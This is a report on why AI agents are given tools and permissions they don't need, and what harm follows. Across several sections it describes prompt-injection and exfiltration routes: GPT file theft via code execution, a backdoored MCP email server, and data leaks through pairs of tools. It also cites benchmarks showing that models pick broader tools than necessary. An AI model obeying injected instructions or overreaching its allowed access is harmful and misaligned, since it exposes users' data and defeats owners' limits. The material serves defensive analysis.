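Some companies that sell agent platforms still switch tools on for every agent by default. UnifyApps gives each agent on its platform web search, a slower research tool, Python code execution, and generators for images, charts, spreadsheets, slide decks and other files. UnifyApps' *Default agent tools* says these work "without any explicit wiring from you". An agent that answers questions from the leave policy would start with all of these tools, although it needs none of them. An owner can apparently restrict the set, since the documentation briefly mentions deciding which tools an agent may use. But when an agent picks the wrong tool for finding information, UnifyApps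 recommends clearer instructions, which leave the tool in place.

The same default can be reasonable in another product. Microsoft offers an agent for running systems on Azure, its cloud service, with Python and a shell that need no setup. Investigating a failing server plausibly requires both, and the code runs in an isolated container that limits what it can reach. But a platform's designers choose defaults before they know what any particular agent is for, so an agent with a narrow purpose will have tools it doesn't need unless somebody removes them.

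Owners can remove a tool only if they notice the setting. In *New ChatGPT Plus feature for GPT-4*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that ChatGPT had gained check boxes for turning off individual tools. The boxes were at the bottom of the settings window, where the user said people with small screens could miss them.

Packages bring in tools in a similar way. GitHub publishes an official MCP server for agents that work with its service. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), the server offered more than 90 tools, including some that delete files and the logs of automated jobs and harmless ones that list proposed code changes. An agent that writes a weekly summary of code changes needs perhaps two or three of them. Errico and colleagues also say that most applications that run agents give users no easy way to allow only a safe subset. All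 three work for companies in the security or MCP business, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, though anyone can check how many tools a public server offers.

Custom GPTs could include an even larger bundle. Zapier, which connects business software, offered an Action advertised as able to "run thousands of actions". Wu, Jaff and colleagues found it in 5.65% of the GPTs that had any Actions. A builder could use it just to have a GPT add rows to one spreadsheet, even though it was designed to do far more.

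Bundles save work for both sides. The company behind a server can't know which functions each agent will need, so it includes everything its customers might want. The developer wants one function working today and has little reason to list the others. Microsoft's Azure agent makes it especially easy to take the whole bundle. Once someone connects an MCP server, the agent finds all its tools automatically. The owner can also create custom agents for particular subjects, each with its own set of tools, but a single entry can add everything from a server to that set. An owner who uses this shortcut for each custom agent gives them all the server's tools, whether or not their subjects require them.

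This matters for sub-agents in general, which are agents that do part of a job for a main agent. Suppose a main agent handles customer complaints and uses a sub-agent to look up order numbers. If the developer's program passes on the main agent's whole tool list, the sub-agent can also issue refunds and write to customers. A sub-agent's purpose is usually narrower than the main agent's, so even a list of only the tools the main agent needs can include some the sub-agent doesn't need. Public evidence on how often developers pass on the full list is lacking.

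### Shared catalogues, copies and leftovers

Larger companies often keep a catalogue of approved tools so that each team doesn't have to write its own. *The Tool You Added For One Agent*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a customer-support team whose function for sending email went into the company's shared catalogue. Six months later, a security engineer found the function in four systems that didn't need to send email: an agent that summarises meeting notes, a bot that checks data quality, an analytics assistant with no clear owner and an abandoned prototype.

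Agents can get tools they don't need without anyone deciding to give them those tools. According to the post, shared tool catalogues usually start as a convenience. One team builds an agent with three tools. Another team copies the program because the connections are tedious to set up, and the two teams then share one tool file so they don't have to keep two versions in step. Later teams load the whole file, so a tool added for one agent goes to all of them. Removing a tool is harder, because someone has to establish that no other agent depends on it, and nobody owns the whole catalogue.

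The post names no company, and the case is tidy enough that it may combine several, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, each step is an ordinary way for programmers to save time, and agents end up with unneeded tools whenever they load a shared catalogue without their own list of tools.

Copying also spreads unneeded tools, on a smaller scale. Every customer who installed ServiceNow's example agent got its excess permission without having to choose it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, followed three GPT stores for ten months and found more than 705 GPTs with nearly identical names and descriptions. That suggests copying, though it doesn't prove that anyone copied the tool settings too. OpenAI's builder also has a command for duplicating a GPT, so a GPT made for a new job can easily start with the old one's tools.

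Tools can also be left over from a trial. Custom GPTs appear to include a real case of this, whereas OWASP's example of a forgotten development plugin is hypothetical. Wu, Jaff and colleagues' list of the most common Actions from outside developers includes "Swagger Petstore", a sample interface for an imaginary pet shop that programmers use to learn how to describe a service to other software. It appeared in 0.20% of the GPTs with Actions, or about 11 of the GPTs studied. The builders most likely loaded it to see how Actions worked and then published their GPTs without removing it. The list also includes "Get weather data", in 0.47%, which could be another sample or a working weather tool.

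Leftover tools remain because people rarely return to a finished agent. Zhang and colleagues found that only 25% of GPTs ever received an update, so the other 75% kept the tools they were published with. Many of those GPTs were hobby projects, so company agents may get more attention, but the abandoned prototype in the catalogue story suggests that some don't.

Builders also add some unrelated tools deliberately, to earn money. Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggests recipes and diet plans, had a recipe Action that received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, and an advertising Action that received the user's entire question, including health details. No cooking request needs an advertising function, so it fails the plausible-link test, but the builder had an obvious motive for adding it. OpenAI had promised to share revenue with GPT builders but still had no clear scheme for doing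 so in early 2024, as Zhao and colleagues note. Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, was in 3.50% of the GPTs with Actions. Better defaults would not keep out tools like these, because builders choose to add them.

### General-purpose tools chosen to save work

A developer can also give an agent more access than it needs by picking one flexible tool instead of writing several narrow ones. Snowflake, which sells a cloud service for storing and analysing company data, has an official MCP server with a function called "execute_sql" that accepts any query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Errico and colleagues contrast this with a function that only returns the revenue for a given month. An agent that answers questions about monthly revenue needs only the narrow function. With the general one, it can request any data its database account can read, and perhaps change data if the account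 permits it.

People avoid the narrow function because it takes more work. Someone has to write the query, the company's data team has to check it, and the company has to run and maintain its own MCP server. When a manager next asks for revenue by region, someone has to write another function. With "execute_sql", the agent can answer both questions on the first afternoon. It may also answer them wrongly, because the model writes a new query each time and can produce different results for the same question, but this problem appears after the company has already saved the work of building narrow functions.

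Developers therefore add the general tool in response to a reasonable request. Unlike the image generator in a programming GPT, it does the job, and a developer can justify it by naming a question it answers. But it can also do things the agent doesn't need, as could the shell in Cline's issue bot.

### Access that grows after approval

Some agents start with suitable access and gain too much when their job expands. In July 2026, Microsoft described a common way this happens. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job only involves looking and the role is quick to assign. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of designing a role for the new job, the team grants broader access than it intended.

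The write access is justified if fixing problems is now part of the agent's purpose and somebody has updated the description, but the role is too broad. An agent that restarts a stalled service needs permission to restart that service, whereas a general write role may let it change or delete many others. The agent in this example had excess access even before the change, since a broad "Reader" role can include data that the original job never used. The excess was less noticeable while the agent could only read.

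Microsoft describes two other ways this happens. Teams grant an owner or administrator role to get a pilot working, then never narrow it once the agent does its job. They also grant temporary access with no expiry date, which in practice makes it permanent. In both cases the team may intend to reduce the access later, but the agent works and cutting its permissions could break it, so the task isn't urgent. Microsoft also observes that several grants can each look low-risk but together allow actions that no one approved as a whole.

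Microsoft gives no figures and names no customers, and it sells software for managing this kind of access. Its account is still credible as a description of how teams behave under pressure. As in the catalogue story, people had a specific reason to add access at each step but no specific reason to remove it.

An agent's tools can also change without any decision by its owner. An MCP server's developer can add functions to it at any time, and Errico and colleagues write that almost all applications that use MCP servers enable new tools as they appear. In their hypothetical example, a server's operator adds a function that deletes whole code repositories, and every connected agent gains it without its users knowing. If they are right about the applications, a developer who approves every tool on a server can't assume that the list will stay the same.

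In September 2025, someone altered the email-sending tool in an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service, so that it secretly copied every message to an attacker's address. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week, and users whose software always ran the latest version began leaking their email. The tool kept its name, and an agent that sends invoices would still have passed the plausible-link test, because it did need a tool that sends email.

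## What harm can an unneeded tool do?

An unneeded tool does nothing unless the agent calls it. If a policy agent never calls its calendar editor, for example, no event changes. But the owner can't guarantee that the tool will stay unused. An outsider may get the agent to call it, as happened with Cline's issue bot, or the model may choose it for an ordinary request that needed a narrower tool.

Researchers have measured both routes to harm. The best evidence on outsiders comes from tests of real custom GPTs. Because the benchmarks used to study models' own choices involve invented tools, applying their results to a working agent requires more care.

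### Outsiders who trigger the tool

OpenAI let users of a custom GPT get answers drawn from its uploaded files, but tried to stop everyone except the builder from downloading the originals. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, tested that protection on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with uploaded files. An ordinary user got original files from 284 of the 296 GPTs whose builders had turned on code execution (96%), and from none of the 154 without it.

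This happened because ChatGPT copied the files into the workspace where code runs, and its block on downloads covered those files but not new copies made there.

Shen and colleagues found 154,870 GPTs with files in OpenAI's store, and 83,208 of them (54%) had code execution turned on. Using the 96% success rate, they estimate that about 80,000 GPTs, holding some 389,000 files, were exposed. Some of these GPTs needed the tool. A GPT that fills in a Word template has to run code, for example, though one that answers questions about a textbook usually doesn't, and the researchers didn't sort GPTs by purpose. Some builders may also have had to turn on code execution just to upload certain types of file.

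Some of the files were valuable. Two of the researchers reviewed 566 of the PDFs they had obtained and judged that 163 infringed copyright. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, a listed company's internal documents, and certification-exam training material priced at more than $2,000. The builders were arguably first at fault for uploading other people's books, but the code tool then let any user take a complete copy.

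### What the comparison proves

Builders chose the code setting themselves, so the GPTs with code execution may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having more technical builders or different kinds of file. These differences matter little here, because the researchers know how the theft works and a GPT without code execution apparently can't produce a download. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* tells builders whose GPT can't return downloadable files to check first that the code setting is on.

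The zero was therefore almost guaranteed. It confirms that this theft needs the code tool and that a builder who removes the tool prevents it. It doesn't show that the files were otherwise safe, and an earlier study suggests they weren't. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) report getting file contents from all 14 of the GPTs they attacked that had files and code execution, and from all 10 that had files but no code execution. They allowed up to three attempts on each GPT. Without the code tool, a GPT printed the text in the chat instead of offering a download.

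Printed text is less reliable, since a model can leave parts out or invent them. When Shen and colleagues compared the file names that GPTs gave in the chat with the real names, accuracy was 65% without code execution and 84% with it. They also found that while ChatGPT searched a GPT's files, it sent the full text of many of them to the user's browser, where someone monitoring the connection could read it. This leak affected 55% of the files in the GPTs they examined, and it didn't depend on the code tool or the model's accuracy.

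Removing the code tool would have kept users from taking exact copies of the original files, including images and archives that the search function didn't open. A determined user could still have got much of the text.

### Has OpenAI fixed the flaw?

OpenAI warned builders almost from the start that files uploaded to a custom GPT could be downloaded when code execution was on. The warning was on its upload page by 14 November 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023). OpenAI later acknowledged the report from Shen and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to have announced a fix, and it isn't clear whether it has made one.

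OpenAI did repair a related flaw in May 2024. According to *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, all the GPTs that one person used shared a single code workspace, so one GPT could read files the person had given to another. OpenAI also turned code execution off by default for new GPTs. Shen and colleagues took their sample from a list compiled in July 2024, so the download flaw still existed after the repair.

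Two posts on OpenAI's forum give conflicting hints about whether the theft still works in 2026. In *Suddenly, my GPT stopped recognizing the file path for knowledge-base files*, a builder describes a GPT that lost access to an uploaded template in its code workspace for just a day in January, so ChatGPT was evidently still copying uploaded files there. In *Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts*, another builder reports that code execution failed for everyone but them once the GPT had an uploaded file. If that applied to all GPTs, it would block the theft, but it would also block legitimate uses, and the builder describes it as a bug. A builder with private files in a GPT should still assume that users can download them if code execution is on, at least until OpenAI retires custom GPTs in December.

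### Agents that choose more than they need

The second route to harm doesn't require an attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario has six tools, three with narrow access and three with broad access, and any one of them can complete the task. The paper illustrates the problem with a user who asks about her calendar. The agent can use a tool that only reads the calendar, or one that opens her whole workspace, including email and files.

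Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient. Without that check, a model might have chosen a broad tool because the narrow ones wouldn't work.

The agent had up to five turns. The researchers made calls to narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. The agent could then try again, switch to another narrow tool or use a broad one. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried every narrow one.

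The eleven models varied widely. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was over-privileged in 65% of scenarios, and six models exceeded 30%. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate, about 3% when calculated from the paper's breakdown by type of risk. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that had administrator rights or skipped an approval step, and least likely to choose tools that affected many users or systems at once.

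GPT-5.2 turned to broad tools much more often after narrow ones had failed. It went straight to a broad tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but used one after a single narrow tool failed in another 13, and after two failed in 35. A person whose first two tools had failed might also try something different, so part of this behaviour is defensible. But a broad tool exposes more data or grants more power, and here a temporary fault was the only reason to use it. A developer who tests an agent only when every service is working would see very little of this behaviour.

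*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a much larger choice of skills and tools in email, online shopping and file management. In the first task, the model picks one of 20 skills for a request. In the second, it receives a skill with full instructions, including the limits on what the skill may do, and picks from 56 to 62 tools. Each skill and tool has one of five levels of power, from only viewing things to bulk changes and administration, but the models don't see the levels. The broader options usually require less input. A narrow file tool might need a folder name, while a broad one searches everything.

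When choosing a skill, the models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, mostly by picking one more powerful than necessary. When choosing tools, they went beyond the necessary set on 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. The wording of the request mattered more than the model. Failure rates for choosing a skill were 3.3% to 16.7% when the request made the necessary scope clear, and 75.3% to 87.3% when it suggested a wider scope than the user needed.

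Larger models weren't reliably more careful. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on both tasks. The second result is misleading because they count empty or unreadable answers as failures, and GPT-5.4 gave many of those. It chose excess tools on 43.8% of requests, compared with 58.8% for the smaller model.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measured how many tools an agent calls. Their benchmark, OverAct, has 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and smart homes. Each area has six tools that give access to private data. Two annotators identified the smallest set of tools that the literal words of each request require. The main score is the number of tools the agent calls divided by the number in that set, so a score of 2 means the agent called twice as many tools as necessary.

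All seven models averaged more than 1. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest score, 1.18, but it also failed to call about a fifth of the tools it needed. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had the highest, 2.39. Agents called almost no excess tools when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when requests were vague.

The literal standard is strict. When a user asked for an update on her finances, the annotators allowed only the balance of her checking account, and the agent called five tools. Many customers would at least want their savings included. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 340 of the excess calls as if the requests had been their own. They considered 71% of the calls unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. The benchmark overstates the problem somewhat, but people didn't want most of the access it counts as excess.

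| Benchmark | Size | What counts as excess | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPrivBench, by Yang and colleagues | 544 scenarios, 11 models | Using a broad tool while a sufficient narrow one remains untried | About 3% to 65% of scenarios |
| FORTIS, choosing a skill, by Li and colleagues | 600 requests, 10 models | Picking a more powerful skill than necessary | 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, including some with no usable answer |
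| FORTIS, choosing tools | 1,543 requests, 10 models | Picking any tool outside the smallest sufficient set | 43.8% to 61.2% of requests |
| OverAct, by Zhang and colleagues | 720 requests, 7 models | Calling tools that the literal request doesn't require | 1.18 to 2.39 times as many calls as necessary |

Benchmarks can give very different results for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was over-privileged in about 3% of scenarios in ToolPrivBench, but in FORTIS it failed on 40.3% of requests when choosing a skill and picked excess tools on 56.0%. Much of the gap comes from the benchmarks' designs. Yang and colleagues removed scenarios whose descriptions made the broad tools look better, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately made broad tools more convenient. The FORTIS tool-selection task also counts any tool outside the smallest set as over-privilege, even if it is no more powerful than the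 tools in the set.

So none of these percentages is a good estimate of how often a working agent oversteps. Li and colleagues argue that their ambiguous wording is typical of real users. This is plausible, but they can't show it with invented requests. The benchmarks are better evidence about what leads agents to overstep, such as vague requests, failed calls and broad tools that are easier to use.

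### Does excess grow with the number of tools?

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tools available to an agent from 4 to 48. Their score rose with each step until it reached 1.97 at 24 tools, then levelled off, with 2.00 at 36. In a separate test, they added unneeded tools to the list the agent was allowed to use, and excess calls rose roughly in proportion to the number added.

They explain the pattern with a simple model of costs. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that a request needs a certain tool. Leaving out a needed tool has a cost *M*, and calling an unneeded one has a cost *U*. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost when

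*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *U*, which is the same as *p* > *U* / (*U* + *M*).

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as calling an unneeded one, the threshold is 1/10, so the agent should check the savings account whenever there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the user wants it to. The expected number of excess calls is the number of unneeded tools multiplied by the share that clear the threshold. An extra tool therefore adds excess calls only if it seems relevant enough to the request, and as the list grows, fewer of the added tools do.

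Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of their results and don't claim that it describes what happens inside a language model. It fits their finding that vague requests cause more excess calls, since more tools seem relevant to a vague request. Changing the amount of randomness in the models' output made no significant difference, which suggests that the excess calls aren't just occasional slips.

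### Do the results apply to unrelated tools?

Benchmarks only partly show what harm an unneeded tool can do, because they mostly offer broader or additional versions of relevant tools. Any of the six tools in a ToolPrivBench scenario can complete the task. By contrast, a calendar editor in a policy agent can't answer a question about parental leave, so the model has much less reason to choose it.

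The test with up to 48 tools is the closest to this case. Each area in OverAct has only six tools of its own, so Zhang and colleagues filled the longer lists with tools from other areas. Most of a banking agent's 48 tools were for things like medical records and travel bookings. The score levelled off after 24 tools, which suggests that unrelated tools attract few extra calls. They may still attract some, because the score rose between 6 and 24 tools, and every tool added in that range came from another area.

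The score was much higher when the added tools came from the same area instead, reaching 3.60 with 10 tools and 4.21 with 15. This test used only two models and left out precise requests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent with the main experiment, where half of the agents' excess calls looked up further information closely related to the request.

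A policy agent therefore probably won't use its calendar editor to answer ordinary staff questions. General-purpose tools are more worrying, because a shell or code interpreter can do some version of almost any task. If the handbook search fails, an agent with a shell might look for the handbook on the company's file server and open other documents along the way. None of the three benchmarks tested exactly this case, but it combines a failed call with a broad tool that can do the same job, two conditions that increased excessive tool use in ToolPrivBench and FORTIS.

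The main danger with the calendar editor is that an outsider could hide instructions in a document that lead the model to use it, even when the employee's question has nothing to do with the calendar. If the model treats the hidden text as part of the request, a calendar entry seems necessary, and the estimate *p* rises above the threshold.

### Can instructions keep a tool unused?

If an owner keeps a surplus tool, instructing the agent not to misuse it helps, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer tools with the least access and to try others with the same level of access before moving up. The agents chose over-privileged tools less often, but the instruction had less effect after low-access tools failed. In FORTIS, the models could see each skill's limits and still chose tools beyond them.

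Instructions can also make an agent worse at its job. When Zhang and colleagues told agents to access only the minimum data necessary, the average score fell from 1.72 to 1.18, but the agents called only 86% of the tools they needed.

Shen and colleagues tested three instructions that told GPTs to protect their files. One prevented every download when it was the GPT's only instruction, but none when it was combined with any of three ordinary sets of instructions. Another prevented all downloads in two of those combinations and three-quarters of them in the third. A builder would have to test each instruction in each GPT to know whether it worked.

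General safety training doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because a request to read a calendar isn't harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Training aimed directly at the choice of tools worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%. But that is still more than a quarter of scenarios, and most owners can't retrain the model they use.

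### How two harmless tools combine

The harm a tool can do also depends on the other tools the agent has. Suppose a staff agent can look up the leave record of the employee who is asking and also fetch public web pages. Each tool seems safe, because the first shows people only their own records and the second opens only pages that anyone can see.

A web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. If hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to look up a private record and then request a page on the attacker's site with the details in the address, the attacker receives them. This leak requires both tools, one to read the private data and one to send it out. Comet's assistant combined the same two abilities when it read a login code in the user's email and posted it in a public discussion.

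Many tools can send data even though nobody would describe them that way. The policy agent's calendar editor can do this if it can invite guests from outside the company, because the calendar service will email them whatever the agent writes in the event. An agent with four tools that read private data and no way to send anything has no dangerous pair. Adding one unneeded tool that can send data creates four such pairs, one with each reading tool. The same tool would do much less harm in an agent that could read only a public handbook.

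The two tools don't have to belong to the same agent. Before OpenAI separated the code workspaces, a recipe GPT with code execution could read a spreadsheet of finances that its user had earlier uploaded to ChatGPT. Embrace The Red points out that the creator of a malicious GPT could have used this to steal files. An Action connected to the creator's server would have given the GPT an easy way to send them. Checking only the recipe GPT's tool list, or only ChatGPT's, would not have revealed the danger.

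Sometimes even a tool's designers don't know that it can send data. ChatGPT runs code in an isolated workspace, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden route from that workspace to the internet. A single malicious prompt, or a GPT whose builder had planted malicious instructions, could cause ChatGPT to send out a user's messages and uploaded files through this route without her knowledge. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reports that Check Point found the flaw before anyone had exploited it and that OpenAI deployed a full fix on 20 February 2026.

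The flaw complicates the case for confining a code interpreter instead of removing it, because the confinement can fail. An owner whose summariser needs exact counts may reasonably accept that risk. A GPT that only suggests recipes doesn't benefit enough from running code to justify the same risk.

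## Why do reviews let unneeded tools through?

Many organisations review their agents before launch. In a 2026 survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates, a research and consulting firm, 67.8% said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Unneeded tools still get through, probably because nobody has to ask whether the agent needs each tool.

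Suppose the personnel department proposes the staff-policy agent, a developer builds it with a handbook search and a calendar editor, a security team reviews it, and a senior manager approves it. Any of them could ask which staff question requires the agent to edit a calendar, but each has a reason to leave that to someone else.

### From proposal to approval

The proposal stage is the easiest time to question whether an agent needs a tool, because nobody has built anything yet. But a proposal also has to win support, which encourages a broad description of the agent's purpose. "Help staff" sounds more valuable than "answer questions from the leave policy", but it could later justify adding a calendar editor, which the agent doesn't need to answer those questions.

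For *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 59% said they clearly document what their agents are for, and 68% said they review permissions. However, respondents decided for themselves what counted as clear, and a reviewer who is given a purpose as broad as "help staff" has no grounds for objecting to a tool.

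Next, the developer has to connect the agent to the company's systems, and the quickest way is often to use an existing account. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Asked what typically determines an agent's access, 23% chose the requester's permissions, 11% a shared account, and only 18% the agent's own permissions. Just over half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system.

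One advantage of inheriting the user's permissions is that the policy agent can't do anything for an employee that she couldn't do herself. But employees collect permissions over the years. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, on a survey by the identity-security company Delinea, points out that an agent can inherit privileges unrelated to its assignment. If an employee used to run payroll and nobody removed her access, an agent acting under her account may be able to open payroll files while it answers a question about parental leave. A reviewer who accepts "the same access as the user" in effect approves different permissions for each user.

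The security review comes next and covers the model, including whether outsiders can trick it, and the data, including where messages go and who can read them. A team could answer all these questions well without looking at the tool list. None of the surveys asked reviewers what they examine, so how often this happens is unknown.

The security company Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers provides some indirect evidence. Respondents had to name their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do ranked last, chosen by only a quarter, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, along with human oversight and external containment. Since each person could name only two controls, many who didn't choose permissions may still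 define them but consider them less important. The ranking suggests that a reviewer is more likely to ask how the agent has been told to behave than what it can do.

The people who know the job best may not take part in the review. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) reports on an older survey by the identity-security company SailPoint, which found that agents typically received fast-tracked access through the IT department alone. Awareness of what data agents could reach was 71% for IT teams, 47% for compliance teams and 39% for legal teams. An IT specialist can judge whether a calendar connection is secure, but it takes someone from personnel to say that the agent will never need to book anything.

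Someone more senior usually gives final approval. According to SecureWorld, chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of deployments, while the head of security has that authority in 15.8% of organisations. Someone who approves dozens of agents will probably rely on summaries, which are unlikely to list every function. A chief information officer who could question a calendar editor may therefore not know that the agent has one.

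### Who owns an agent's access?

Reports on the surveys tend to exaggerate how confused organisations are about who owns AI agents' access. The full headline of Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, for example, says that at most companies "nobody knows". Baron found that 28% of respondents named security as the main owner of how agents log in and reach systems, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT, and 9% the team that manages identities and access, while only 9% said there was no clear owner. The differences between these answers don't necessarily show confusion, because different companies can sensibly give the job to different teams.

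The evidence of a gap is better for individual agents. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Help Net Security reports that in Delinea's survey, only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an agent's use of sensitive data to the person who had authorised it.

Two executives at security companies disagree about who should be responsible for AI agents. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the head of security for the limits on what the agent can access. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that Jason Meller of 1Password, which makes password and access software, would hold whoever authorised the agent's access accountable for what it does with that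 access.

Under Nandakumara's rule, the head of personnel would be answerable for the policy agent's access to the calendar, and under Meller's, whoever connected it would be. Meller's rule suits unneeded tools better because it makes one person answerable for each grant, but the developer who connected the calendar may not know the agent's purpose well enough to defend the decision. The grant needs the agreement of someone who knows the purpose and someone who knows what the tool can do, and in a large company these are seldom the same person.

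### After the agent goes live

An approval reflects the agent as it was on the day it was approved. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, EMA found that 34.2% of organisations check that an agent is authorised when it attempts an action, while 37.6% rely on periodic policy reviews and 21.3% rely on standing permissions.

Checking each action, as EMA recommends, would stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but it wouldn't remove a tool the agent doesn't need. If the policy agent's permissions include editing the training calendar, every edit will pass the check, including one that an attacker has arranged. A periodic review can catch the problem if the reviewer asks whether the agent needs the permission as well as whether someone once approved it.

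An agent's access may also stop matching what was approved. 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. Help Net Security reports that at about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data they weren't approved to access. This survey compares agents' access with what somebody approved, whereas the other surveys mostly cover whether agents have too much access. Meller says the usual order is deployment, then governance, then an incident, and only then a real policy.

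The tools on an MCP server can change after approval. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 14% of organisations in the EMA survey let agents connect through MCP without restriction. Most of the others keep an approved list, but only 49% of those that do have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it.

Some agents never reach a reviewer, so better questions on the review form would not affect them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 418-person survey (2026), 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so several times.

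Reviews can also miss pilots. A team may give a trial agent generous access because the trial is small and short, then lose interest without shutting the agent down. Infosecurity Magazine reports, from the EMA survey, that many pilots that had been paused indefinitely or discontinued still had their access. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that didn't reach production, and 19% of respondents said they had been paused indefinitely and 12% said discontinued or abandoned. These are shares of respondents, not of pilots, so Infosecurity Magazine's statement that 30% of pilots had been paused or discontinued appears to be a misreading.

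In the survey of 418 people, only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. An abandoned pilot is easy to overlook because it causes no complaints and is on nobody's list of live systems. But its access can still work, as thieves showed when they used Drift's tokens.

### How good is the survey evidence?

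The table shows the question in each survey that comes closest to the subject of surplus tools.

| Survey | Who paid for it | Respondents | Closest finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence, which sells security for applications and agents | 202, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 32.7% give agents only the access their task requires |
| Cloud Security Alliance, reported by Baron | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | 228 | 74% agree that agents often get more access than necessary |
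| Cloud Security Alliance, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* | Token Security, which sells management of non-human accounts | 418 | 59% clearly document an agent's purpose |
| Illumio | Illumio, which sells network security | 1,100 | A quarter name defining what an agent may do as a main control |
| 1Password | 1Password, which is building a system to control agents' credentials | 1,000, at large US companies | At about four in ten organisations, agents reach data outside their approval |
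| Delinea | Delinea, which sells identity security | IT and security leaders, and other employees | 42% of leaders can't automatically remove access when a session ends |

Press coverage makes it easy to count one survey twice. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* attributes the 74% figure to a survey commissioned by Aembit, while other articles attribute it to the Cloud Security Alliance. Both descriptions refer to the same survey of 228 people, which Aembit financed and helped to write. The Token Security survey is separate, but the alliance ran both surveys in January 2026, and some people may have answered both.

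The best-known result comes from EMA, which found that 94% of respondents were confident (48.5% very, 45.5% somewhat) that their agents had no more access than needed. Yet only 32.7% give agents least-privilege access. SecureWorld breaks down the rest: 38.1% grant broad standing access and review it periodically, 7.9% grant broad access and rarely or never review it, nearly 11% give the agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% have no consistent process.

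If 94% of respondents were confident and 67.3% didn't use least privilege, at least 61.3% were confident without using it, because 94 + 67.3 − 100 = 61.3. If only the very confident count, the minimum falls to 15.8%, so the size of this group depends heavily on how much confidence "somewhat" expresses.

A manager who grants broad access but reviews it every quarter may be confident because they believe the reviews have removed the excess. TechInformed describes the provisioning question as being about *new* agents, so the answers don't reflect any access removed later.

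Answers also vary widely between surveys. Baron found that only 17% of respondents were very confident that their agents had clearly defined identities and appropriate access, about a third of EMA's figure for a similar question. In EMA's survey, 94% had at least some confidence in their own agents, but 74% of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often get too much access. The samples and wording differ, and people may be more willing to criticise agents in general than the ones they are responsible for.

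All the sponsors sell products that address the problem their survey describes. This influences which questions people get, though it doesn't make the answers false. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against real permissions.

A bigger limitation is that almost all the survey questions are about access in general, not unneeded tools. A company that has tightly restricted its policy agent's calendar editor can truthfully report least privilege, even though the agent doesn't need the editor. The surveys are reasonable evidence that organisations often fail to match access to the task and that their controls weaken after launch, but they provide very little evidence of how often reviewers approve a tool with no link to the agent's job.

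### What official guidance asks of reviewers

The most detailed government advice comes from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (the "Five Eyes" countries), which published it jointly on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

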